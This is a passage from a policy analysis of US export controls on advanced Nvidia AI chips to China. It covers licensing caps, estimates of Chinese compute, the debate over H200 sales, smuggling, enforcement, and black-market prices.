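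The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over this kind of access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Licenses for five countries

The November 2026 rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with no threshold and regardless of what the buyer plans to do with them. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with US investigators. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, the products, their TPP and the quantity. BIS will therefore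 have a count of the chips going to these countries. It could later use that count to set allocations, though it has not announced any.

BIS chose the five countries because it saw a higher risk of diversion there. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said the four Southeast Asian countries had been hubs for chips bound for China or rented by Chinese AI companies. He called Brazil the outlier and suggested its weaker rules on disclosing who runs a business might explain its inclusion.

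The November 2026 rule does not appear to have changed the conditions for selling H200s to China. Detailed legal summaries mention no changes to the testing requirement, the 50 percent ceiling or the limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s.

### Fixed numbers, shares and limits per customer

The table converts the caps into H200s, using 15,832 TPP per chip.

| Cap | TPP | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Rented to Chinese and other embargoed customers by one data center or linked group, without a license | 12 million | 757 |
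| AI Diffusion Rule: small orders per customer per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| Reported limit per Chinese company | 1.19 to 1.58 billion | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| 50 percent ceiling for China and Macau (CNAS estimate) | 14.1 billion | 890,000 |

These limits aren't very consistent. Under the reported limit, one Chinese company can buy 50% more H200s for use in China than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to all of India for three years. That is also 99 times as many as all Chinese companies together may rent from one foreign data center before a license is needed. The gap is partly justified, since the rental threshold also covers much better chips than the H200. But a Chinese company that wants to use H200s abroad faces a far lower limit than one that wants to use them in Shenzhen,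 where US officials have much less chance of inspecting them.

A fixed cap is easy to understand and check, but it goes out of date. If BIS sets the cap in TPP, it covers fewer chips with each generation. The country allocation of 790 million TPP equals 49,900 H200s but only about 14,600 B300s. A cap on the number of chips instead becomes looser as chips improve. The limit of 75,000 chips per company works reasonably well only because the January 2026 rule also limits how powerful each chip can be.

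A cap set as a share of a total adjusts as that total changes, but its effect depends on which total BIS uses. According to WilmerHale, BIS already interprets an older rule as requiring a license if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's computing power. Under that test alone, a Chinese company could rent 50,000 chips from a data center with 100,000 without a license, but would need one to rent 60 from a data center with 100. The new threshold covers large rentals like the first, and the old test still covers small data centers built mainly for one Chinese customer.

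Per-customer limits depend on how BIS defines a customer. If it counts each legal entity, a company can multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. Counting by ultimate parent, as BIS does for headquarters in the November 2026 rule, prevents the simplest version of this. But a company can still spin off a business that it controls through contracts or loans, or ask an unrelated company to buy for it. BIS evidently expected this, since it asks data centers to look for indirect control as well as ownership.

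Buyers have the most reason to split orders where small amounts need no license, because BIS may never see those orders. Thirty small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule would have produced no license applications for BIS to compare. Under the limit per Chinese company, each buyer has to apply, so BIS can ask who owns it and where the chips will go, and check whether another applicant has given the same address. Where small orders need no license, BIS could reduce splitting by requiring a short report on every order, as it now does for American buyers in the five countries.

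## How much computing power the permitted chips would add

CNAS estimates that the 50 percent ceiling would let China buy the equivalent of 890,000 H200s. The effect on Chinese AI companies depends on how many chips they would have without these imports, so analysts compare the imports with China's own chip production.

### Putting different chips on one scale

Analysts multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's TPP and add up the results. They usually divide the total by the H200's TPP to express it in "H200-equivalents". Some use the H100, which has the same TPP. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,032, according to the Reuters explainer *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, so it counts as 0.76 of an H200.

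The size of the increase depends on the baseline. McGuire compares imports with the chips Chinese factories will make in the same year, and calculates that 1 million H200s would raise the AI computing power China installs in 2026 by 250 percent. IAPS finds that sales at the full ceiling would raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent against its projected 2026 baseline. That baseline can hardly include every AI chip in China, because if 890,000 H200s are an increase of 250 percent, the starting point is about 356,000, and China has far more than that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and computing power rented from Western cloud companies. The full ceiling would add about a third to that total.

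The table gives the main estimates. CNAS published its figure for Chinese output, and the other three come from dividing the imports by the stated gain.

| Estimate | Imports (H200-equivalents) | Compared with Chinese output in 2026 | Chinese output this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, March 2026 | up to 1 million | about 4 times | about 250,000 |
| IAPS | 890,000 | over 2.5 times | at most 356,000 |
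| CNAS | 890,000 | over 2 times | 390,000 |
| McGuire, January 2026 | 1 million | 2.5 times | 400,000 |

A month earlier, in December 2025, McGuire had assumed higher Chinese output, deliberately taking the high end of public forecasts. Under that assumption, Huawei would make 1 million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half Ascend 950s, a newer model with about half the H200's TPP. Those chips would equal about 630,000 H200s in computing power, so 1 million H200s would add about 160 percent instead of 250 percent.

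### One estimate worked through

CNAS averaged two forecasts of Chinese production in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a stronger chip, the 910D, which CNAS assumed would match an H100. In H200-equivalents:

SemiAnalysis: 300,000 × 0.76 = 228,000

Bloomberg: (600,000 × 0.76) + (100,000 × 1) = 556,000

Average: (228,000 + 556,000) ÷ 2 = 392,000

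CNAS rounds this to 390,000. Dividing 890,000 by 390,000 gives 2.28, so the permitted chips would come to more than twice Chinese output.

CNAS warned that production could be much higher, and a newer forecast is more than twice as high. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026 (750,000 Ascend 950PRs, 320,000 Ascend 950DTs and 430,000 910Cs), equivalent to 880,000 H100s. At that level of production, exports up to the full ceiling would roughly double China's new supply instead of more than tripling it.

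The next table shows how the gain changes with Chinese output and the number of H200s that arrive. The top row assumes that a tenth of the ceiling arrives, and the bottom row assumes two million chips, the number that Saif Khan, the former White House official, thought the rule would allow.

| H200s delivered | Gain if China makes 390,000 (CNAS) | Gain if China makes 880,000 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
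| 89,000 | 23% | 10% |
| 890,000 | 228% | 101% |
| 2,000,000 | 513% | 227% |

The top row is closest to what happened. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the October quarter equals about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each, and it sold much less in the quarter before. So the actual gain in 2026 was probably nearer 10 or 20 percent than the 250 percent that dominated the debate in January.

Epoch AI's forecast may be too high because it includes 240,000 chips that would use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from two Chinese companies, CXMT and XMC. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. Without those chips, Huawei's output would be about 760,000 H200-equivalents, and the full ceiling would add 117 percent. Epoch AI also expects the 430,000 910Cs to use up memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in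 earlier years. The 910Cs account for more than a third of the year's computing power, and Huawei could not make as many in 2027 without finding more foreign memory.

TPP also overstates what Huawei's chips can do. DeepSeek measured the 910C at 60 percent of an H100's performance, compared with 76 percent by TPP. Using DeepSeek's figure in the CNAS calculation lowers Chinese output to 320,000 and raises the gain to 278 percent.

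### Memory bandwidth and running models

Memory bandwidth matters more than TPP when a finished model is answering users, so analysts consider it separately. IAPS finds that the boost for running models would be even greater than the 250 percent for processing power. The specifications of Huawei's chips explain why:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
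| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT (due in early 2027) | about 16,000 | 9,600 |

The H200 has 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C, a larger lead than it has in processing power. The CNAS baseline consists mostly of 910Cs. If the 910D's memory were as fast as the 910C's, exports at the full ceiling would raise China's new memory bandwidth by about 267 percent, compared with 228 percent for processing power.

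Huawei's newer chips change this. Epoch AI says Huawei built the 950PR with slower, more plentiful memory and aimed it at reading a user's request, which needs processing power more than bandwidth. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is nearly as good as an H200 at writing the reply. With Epoch AI's mix of chips, the full ceiling would add about 110 percent to new bandwidth and 101 percent to processing power, so the two measures are nearly the same.

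IAPS also estimates that with 100,000 H200s, DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reports. That number depends heavily on how much each person uses the service. People who run AI agents all day use far more computing power than people who ask a few questions a week, so the same chips would serve far fewer of them.

### How far the US lead would shrink

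The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, chips made in 2026 would give the United States 21 times as much AI computing power as China if developers worked with 8-bit numbers. Under the same conditions, the US would get 49 times as much if developers made full use of Blackwell's 4-bit calculations.

The institute then modeled unrestricted H200 sales in nine scenarios. In each, Chinese buyers spend as much as it had assumed they would spend on Blackwell chips, but get 70 percent as much computing power for their money. The Chinese government adds up to $15 billion in subsidies, and some Blackwells still arrive through smuggling. In the scenarios where chip supply is fixed, every chip made for China also reduces what American buyers get. The US lead falls to between 1.3 and 4.0 times with 8-bit numbers, and to between 2.1 and 6.7 times with 4-bit numbers.

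These results describe a policy that the government did not adopt. The institute published them in December 2025, before BIS set the 50 percent ceiling. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites the institute's estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips if nothing stopped it.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, about 26 times Huawei's 880,000. As a rough estimate, if 890,000 of Nvidia's went to China under the ceiling, the rest of its shipments would be about 12.5 times what China received from both companies. If only 89,000 went, the ratio would be about 24. This leaves out other chipmakers, and Nvidia sells to many countries besides the United States. Even so, the ceiling appears to allow enough sales to halve the lead in new chips while still keeping China's computing power below that of the United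 States, which was the aim BIS gave for it.

A single company could gain proportionally much more than the country as a whole. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data center had in March 2026. China has no data center close to that size. Epoch AI estimated in November that a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, by then the world's largest. The reported limit of 75,000 to 100,000 chips per company would keep any one buyer from getting 280,000, unless several companies pooled their chips.

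### The case for selling

According to Phillips-Robins, Trump officials argue that Nvidia would draw customers away from Chinese chipmakers and deprive them of the revenue and feedback they need to improve their products. Under Secretary Kessler similarly argues that controlled sales strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the argument at greater length in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. ITIF says that sales move money from Chinese competitors to American firms, which can spend it on research into the next generation of chips, and that they keep Chinese developers using CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Switching between CUDA and Huawei's platform, CANN, is slow and expensive, so developers who have moved to Huawei may never come back.

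ITIF's best evidence is Beijing's behavior. Washington allowed H20 sales in August 2025, and in September the Chinese government told companies not to buy Nvidia's products. If Beijing thought American chips mainly helped China, it would have had little reason to refuse them. McGuire thinks Beijing was holding out for better chips, and Washington did offer the H200 three months later. But Chinese officials also resisted the H200, which fits ITIF's explanation better.

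The sales would bring American companies a modest financial benefit. Selling 890,000 H200s at $27,000 each would bring in $24 billion, while Nvidia's data center business took in $89 billion in the July quarter alone. Much of the $24 billion would not be extra revenue if Nvidia had to make new H200s with memory it could have used in Blackwells.

ITIF also argues that China does not need the H200 to compete. It says China has a surplus of computing power and about a quarter of the world's data center capacity, against 44 percent for the United States. It cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, as saying that electricity limits AI more than chips do. These are the weakest parts of its case. The figures CNAS used for AI supercomputers give China only about 14 percent of the world total. ITIF itself reports strong Chinese demand for the H200, which would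 be odd if China had a surplus. And if China has plenty of electricity, as ITIF says, then it lacks chips, and buying H200s from the United States would ease that shortage.

### The case against

McGuire argues that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that the American advantage rests on hardware. The computing power used to train a leading model has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, so China's shortage gets worse as long as its factories cannot keep up. DeepSeek has said publicly that computing power is its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025.

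McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power in one year than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. That number of chips is more than three times the ceiling BIS chose a month later. A tenth of the ceiling would not add that much computing power.

Opponents also worry about what China would do with its own chips. McGuire thinks companies with enough H200s at home could install Chinese chips in data centers abroad, where American cloud companies face little Chinese competition. CNAS shares this concern and adds that US chipmakers will use the H200 as a precedent for selling better chips. Huawei's statements in 2026 give the first worry some support. In Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, explains that Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because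 it cannot meet demand at home. H200s would ease that demand, which could free Huawei chips for export.

Supporters answer that the H200 is an old chip, and Nvidia has advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times better at running models. The Institute for Progress found that this figure compares Blackwell's best case with the H200's worst. It divided the 30 by 2, because developers rarely use the 4-bit calculations Nvidia assumed, by 3.5, because buyers can connect H200s in larger groups than Nvidia did, and by 2.5, because H200s are cheaper. That leaves Blackwell 1.7 times better per dollar. The institute concedes that the gap is roughly 2.5 to 5 times for large models on ordinary H200 servers.

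### Whether imports slow Chinese chipmaking

The two sides mostly agree that Beijing wants to stop depending on American chips, but they disagree about whether Huawei would sell fewer chips if Nvidia sold more. If it would, H200 sales would slow a rival, which might justify some extra computing power for China. If Huawei would sell every chip it can make in any case, H200s would add to China's total.

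The Institute for Progress and McGuire think imports would add to China's total computing power, because Huawei's output is limited by a shortage of parts rather than a lack of customers. The shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States bars the three big foreign makers from selling to China. Processors do not seem to be the main problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they made nothing else.

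The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this view. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes Huawei's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up" at its September conference. Reuters, as cited by Inc. Russia, reported that the HBM shortage pushed the price of an Ascend 950DT above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. An H200 at $27,000 has about twice the processing power, or about 2.7 times as much per dollar. Companies would not pay Huawei's price if they could easily get enough of a better chip.

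A leaked transcript from DeepSeek supports the same conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence. It purports to record a meeting on May 20, 2026, between the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors, but OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed its authenticity. In it, Liang says that computing power is the main gap with the United States, that DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Hopper chips, and that it takes four Ascend 950s to match one Nvidia chip. The ratio is plausible, since a Blackwell B200 has 4.5 times the TPP of a 950. If the 20,000 figure is also right, 75,000 H200s would give a company of DeepSeek's size almost five times as much computing power as before, while adding under 3 percent to the national total.

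Liang also said that the only problem with Chinese chips was that factories could not make enough of them, according to 張's *DeepSeek投資者交流會內容曝光 梁文鋒直指Nvidia護城河快速瓦解*. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he said DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips less than its bigger competitors do because it can "acquire some noncompliant chips". Liang reportedly said DeepSeek bought 16,000 Ascend 950s mainly to support the domestic industry. If so, DeepSeek would have placed that order even if it had been able to buy H200s.

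The supporters' argument could still hold if H200 sales lowered Huawei's prices. While H200 shipments were stalled, Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Hundreds of thousands of H200s would have made it harder for Huawei to charge $37,000 for a weaker chip, so it could have earned less even if it sold just as many chips.

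Less money probably would not have slowed China much, though. Progress depends heavily on whether CXMT, the country's largest maker of working memory, can learn to produce HBM. CXMT's main difficulty is technical. It made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from ordinary memory, and H200 sales would take almost no revenue from it. Beijing also protects Huawei's market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a Bernstein estimate that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent, partly because China is pushing domestic suppliers to cover up to 80 percent of demand.

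The argument about software is stronger. *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has made models run much faster on the Ascend 950DT but still relies on Nvidia chips to train large models. Cutting off Nvidia would push developers to solve that problem sooner, but Beijing is already pushing them. The Institute for Progress notes that the government had DeepSeek work with Huawei, and that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result, even though it owned Nvidia chips. H200 sales might delay the switch to Huawei but are unlikely to prevent it.

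Phillips-Robins thinks the number of chips matters more than whether the United States sells them. If sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the H200s would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad, so the net gain would be small. Sales of several million could radically change the competition. The November 2026 rule on remote access weakens the first part of this argument, because Chinese companies would be able to rent fewer chips abroad, leaving fewer for the H200s to replace.

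The balance may also shift as Huawei's chips improve. Many of the forecasts behind the case against sales assumed that Huawei would not match the H200 until late 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT, which on paper has slightly more processing power than the H200 and twice the memory bandwidth, is now due in the first quarter of 2027. If Huawei could make the 960DT in large numbers, the H200 would compete with it directly, and ITIF's argument would become more convincing. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to prevent production on that scale, and estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

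## Diversion after sale and outside the licensed channel

Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the October quarter provided about as much computing power as 89,000 H200s. Smugglers had probably brought in several times that much by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad.

### Four routes to restricted computing power

A Chinese company or institute that cannot get a license has four main ways to use an advanced American chip. It can get a licensed chip from the original buyer after delivery, buy a smuggled one, order through a subsidiary in another country, or rent chips in someone else's data center. Renting abroad has mostly been legal, so it usually transfers capability without diverting chips.

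| Route | Does laboratory testing affect it? | Does a volume cap affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed buyer passes chips on after delivery | No, the laboratory finishes before export | Only by limiting how many licensed chips there are to pass on |
| A smuggler brings in unlicensed chips | No, the chips never reach a laboratory | No, BIS cannot count exports that nobody declares |
| A Chinese company buys through a foreign subsidiary | No, the testing rule covers only buyers in China and Macau | No, BIS never enforced the country allocations that might have limited it |
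| A Chinese company rents chips abroad | No | Yes, since November 2026, when renting out more than 12,000,000 TPP began to require a license |

Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies are subject to the same BIS license requirement as their parents. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, reports that the Commerce Department clarified in 2026 that a buyer headquartered in China needs a license wherever it takes delivery. According to Legis1, Representative Bill Huizenga pressed Under Secretary Kessler in July about BIS guidance from May 31 because it appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. If that is what BIS meant, a company that buys a smuggled server runs little risk of losing it.

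### What the buyer of a licensed chip promises

When BIS licenses a sale, it relies on promises from the exporter and the buyer about military use, remote users, customer checks and site security. The January 2026 rule sets almost no standards for the documents behind these promises.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its summary that buyers would screen customers with "rigorous" procedures, but the binding text requires only a description of them. When applying, the exporter submits a list of the cloud users the buyer then intends to serve. The text includes nothing about updating this list, though a cloud company may gain hundreds of customers before the chips arrive.

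Remote use is the hardest part to check. IAPS doubts that BIS could detect a Chinese company sending model weights over a network inside China, or identify who is using a rented chip. Tang and Tran point out that shell companies can hide the real user and that military-civil fusion blurs the difference between commercial and military work. A university laboratory might rent H200s for both medical imaging and missile guidance, and the cloud company's records could look the same for either use.

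IAPS also argues that BIS has almost no leverage once the chips have left, because a buyer that gets hundreds of thousands in one transaction may not care if BIS refuses to approve more. But buyers got far fewer. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, a small part of the reported limit per company. They therefore had good reason to stay in BIS's favor for most of 2026. Much of that reason disappeared when Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

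### Inspections inside China

BIS can also conduct a post-shipment verification, in which an export control officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and in their licensed use. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 642 of these for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. There were 9.35 million exports in that time, so BIS selected about one in 14,600. Those figures cover all goods, most of them much less sensitive than AI chips. Licensed H200s go to so few companies that BIS could plausibly visit every one.

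BIS did not always complete or act on the checks it chose to make. The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open in its tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, BIS had not added the Chinese parties to its internal watch list, which it uses to screen later license applications. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. BIS accepted the recommendations but rejected the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, saying the auditors had examined only one part of that enforcement.

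BIS has few people to make these visits. Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) cited reports that BIS had two inspection officers for all of China. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*, a news agency report on a February 2026 hearing, quotes Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove saying that BIS had "only 11 export control officers" making checks overseas. In July, Kessler (2026) said BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad and asked for 65. His figure may include recent hires or staff who do not make inspections.

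Officers also need Beijing's cooperation to carry out checks in China. China allowed none for more than two years before October 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*. BIS then adopted a policy of penalizing companies whose checks were delayed, and later completed more than 90 checks. Kurland (2024) told the Senate that in 2023 BIS put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List, a public warning to exporters, because they failed to schedule checks in time. Assistant Secretary David Peters said in February 2026 that he had not yet seen evidence of long delays.

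An officer who visits the buyer can count servers and compare serial numbers, but the buyer knows the date in advance, and the officer can't tell from the visit who has been using the servers remotely. Finding that out would take customer records and network logs, which the buyer controls.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

All estimates of smuggling are inferred from partial evidence. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites the best-known single-year figure, about 140,000 advanced chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion in 2024. CNAS (2025) published some of the underlying evidence from a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers said how much stock they had, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these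 data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several can advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a more recent estimate, covering all smuggling through 2025. It counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting, then allows for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

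The bottom of Epoch AI's range is roughly what investigators and journalists have already found, and everything above it depends on how much they missed. The median is about three quarters of CNAS's estimate of the 50 percent ceiling, so smugglers may have moved almost as much computing power in a few years as the January 2026 rule would allow by license. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* gives a much higher figure of two million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 and attributes it to Epoch AI. That figure is above the top of Epoch AI's range but close to the total for all AI chips in China that Epoch AI's numbers imply, so the article may have confused the smuggled total with the overall total.

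Trade statistics provide a separate check for diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference were all H100 servers at about $36,000 per chip, it would represent about 88,000 chips. But import records usually list the country that made the goods, and export records list the next destination. Legal shipments of Malaysian-made servers without restricted chips through Hong Kong could therefore explain part of the gap.

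Searches of individual records find far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these chips went to institutions with ties to the government and the defense industry. That many chips could matter a good deal to a weapons laboratory, even though they add almost nothing to China's total computing power.

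### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, federal prosecutors in Houston unsealed a smuggling case over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $27,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,900 chips, less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. Peters (2026) cited indictments in that district and in Florida as evidence that enforcement was working.

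Kessler described a later and much larger case, an indictment of three people over an alleged multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. This is apparently the March 2026 case against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. According to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, the case cut off much of the black-market supply. If the allegations are true, they also show how much diversion had gone unnoticed until then.

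The US and Singaporean governments are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Fernholz reports that Megaspeed has been at the center of the trade in offshore computing power for Chinese companies, and that Bloomberg linked another company connected to its former executive Alice Huang to smuggling chips into a Shanghai data center. Nvidia has defended Megaspeed's data centers as legitimate and said its staff inspected them, according to UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*.

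Whether Megaspeed broke export law depends on where the chips went. Renting them to Chinese customers from a data center in Southeast Asia was generally legal at the time, but moving them to Shanghai without a license was not. Nvidia's inspections could show that chips were in the right building on a given day, but not what happened to chips Nvidia did not know about.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

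On November 12, 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported signs of Blackwell hardware in six AI models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April. The companies had published the models' weights, so anyone could examine them.

The method relies on the random numbers that fill a model before training adjusts them. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* explains that a standard algorithm called Philox generates these numbers from a single starting value, or seed. The chip's processing units share the work, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on how many units there are, just as dealing the same deck of cards to five players or six gives different hands. The H100 and H200 have 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

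Training leaves a few of a model's initial weights almost unchanged. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout to find the one that reproduced them, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. They then repeated the calculation on real chips. For one DeepSeek model, a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that the method also gave the right answer for all 24 models tested whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

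This is strong evidence that someone used Blackwell chips to set up the six models, but weaker evidence that the chips also trained them, because a developer could generate the starting numbers on one machine and train on another. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers as saying the result "supports, without proving" that Blackwell also did the training. They thought the only alternative was AMD chips in an unusual configuration, which they ruled out for one model. Soha notes that the public code leaves out two of the six models, and that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

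The study also cannot show where the chips were, the limitation that matters most for export controls, because smuggled and rented chips would leave the same fingerprint. US officials have alleged both smuggling and renting. One told Reuters, in *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia, but did not explain how the government knew. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had both acquired GB300 servers and used others in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

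The method also cannot be used to police the H200 trade. The H200 has the same fingerprint as the H800, which was legal in China until October 2023, and the H100, which was never legal there. Unemployment Labs found that the latest models it examined from Alibaba, Tencent and three other developers still matched this older generation, so their weights do not show whether the chips were legal.

The researchers were less confident about the number of chips. They estimated that some of the training clusters cost $200 million to $300 million at about $70,000 per chip, which implies roughly 2,900 to 4,300 Blackwells each. Renting that many from one foreign data center would now require a license.

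### What black-market prices show

By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. CNA's source said this was about three times the price a year earlier. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"*, a report based on traders' quotes, has similar figures. The table combines these prices with quotes for servers with eight B300s.

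| | H200 server in China (million yuan) | B300 server in China (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.1 to 2.2 | about 4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 4.8 to 5 | about 7 (April) |
| Mid-September 2026 | about 5.75 | no quote |
| Late October 2026 | over 6 | over 20 (Blackwell, model not stated) |

The H200's price shows that Chinese buyers want many more of the chips than they can get. But it is little evidence of how well the US enforces its controls, because BIS had licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s and Beijing was holding up most imports, including the stockpile in Hong Kong.

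The B300 is better evidence on enforcement, because BIS has not licensed it for China and its US price can be compared with the Chinese one. According to the Reuters report in The Standard, a server cost about $500,000 in the US in late 2025 and $550,000 in April. The Chinese price was about 14 percent higher in late 2025 and 80 percent higher in April. By late November, the Chinese price was five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). Traders told Reuters that prices rose sharply after the Supermicro prosecution, which suggests that the prosecution cut supply.

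But a higher price does not prove that fewer chips are arriving, because prices can rise even while smuggling increases if demand grows fast enough. Demand was growing quickly too. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the text that AI models process worldwide rose from 5 percent in March 2025 to 32 percent a year later. Prices can also fall with no change in enforcement, as in 2024, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China* attributed a drop in H100 prices mainly to the upcoming H200.

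These are also asking prices in a thin market. Shanghai Metals Market found that most sellers wanted to sell at least 32 servers at a time, while about 60 percent of buyers' inquiries were for fewer than ten. A buyer who urgently needs one server may pay much more than a large company would.

High prices also make smuggling more profitable. Ferreira found B300 servers on sale for up to $3.4 million, so someone who bought one in the United States for about $600,000 could make up to $2.8 million before expenses. Peters told Congress that the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. If BIS valued the server at its US price, the largest fine would be about $1.2 million, less than half the markup. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people US authorities can arrest.

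### Whether legal sales reduce smuggling

Some supporters of H200 sales expect them to take business away from smugglers, which is economically plausible. In December 2025, Nvidia planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight H200s, roughly 15 percent below the gray-market price, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, which cites Reuters. A company that could buy legally would save money, get Nvidia's support and avoid the risk of US sanctions.

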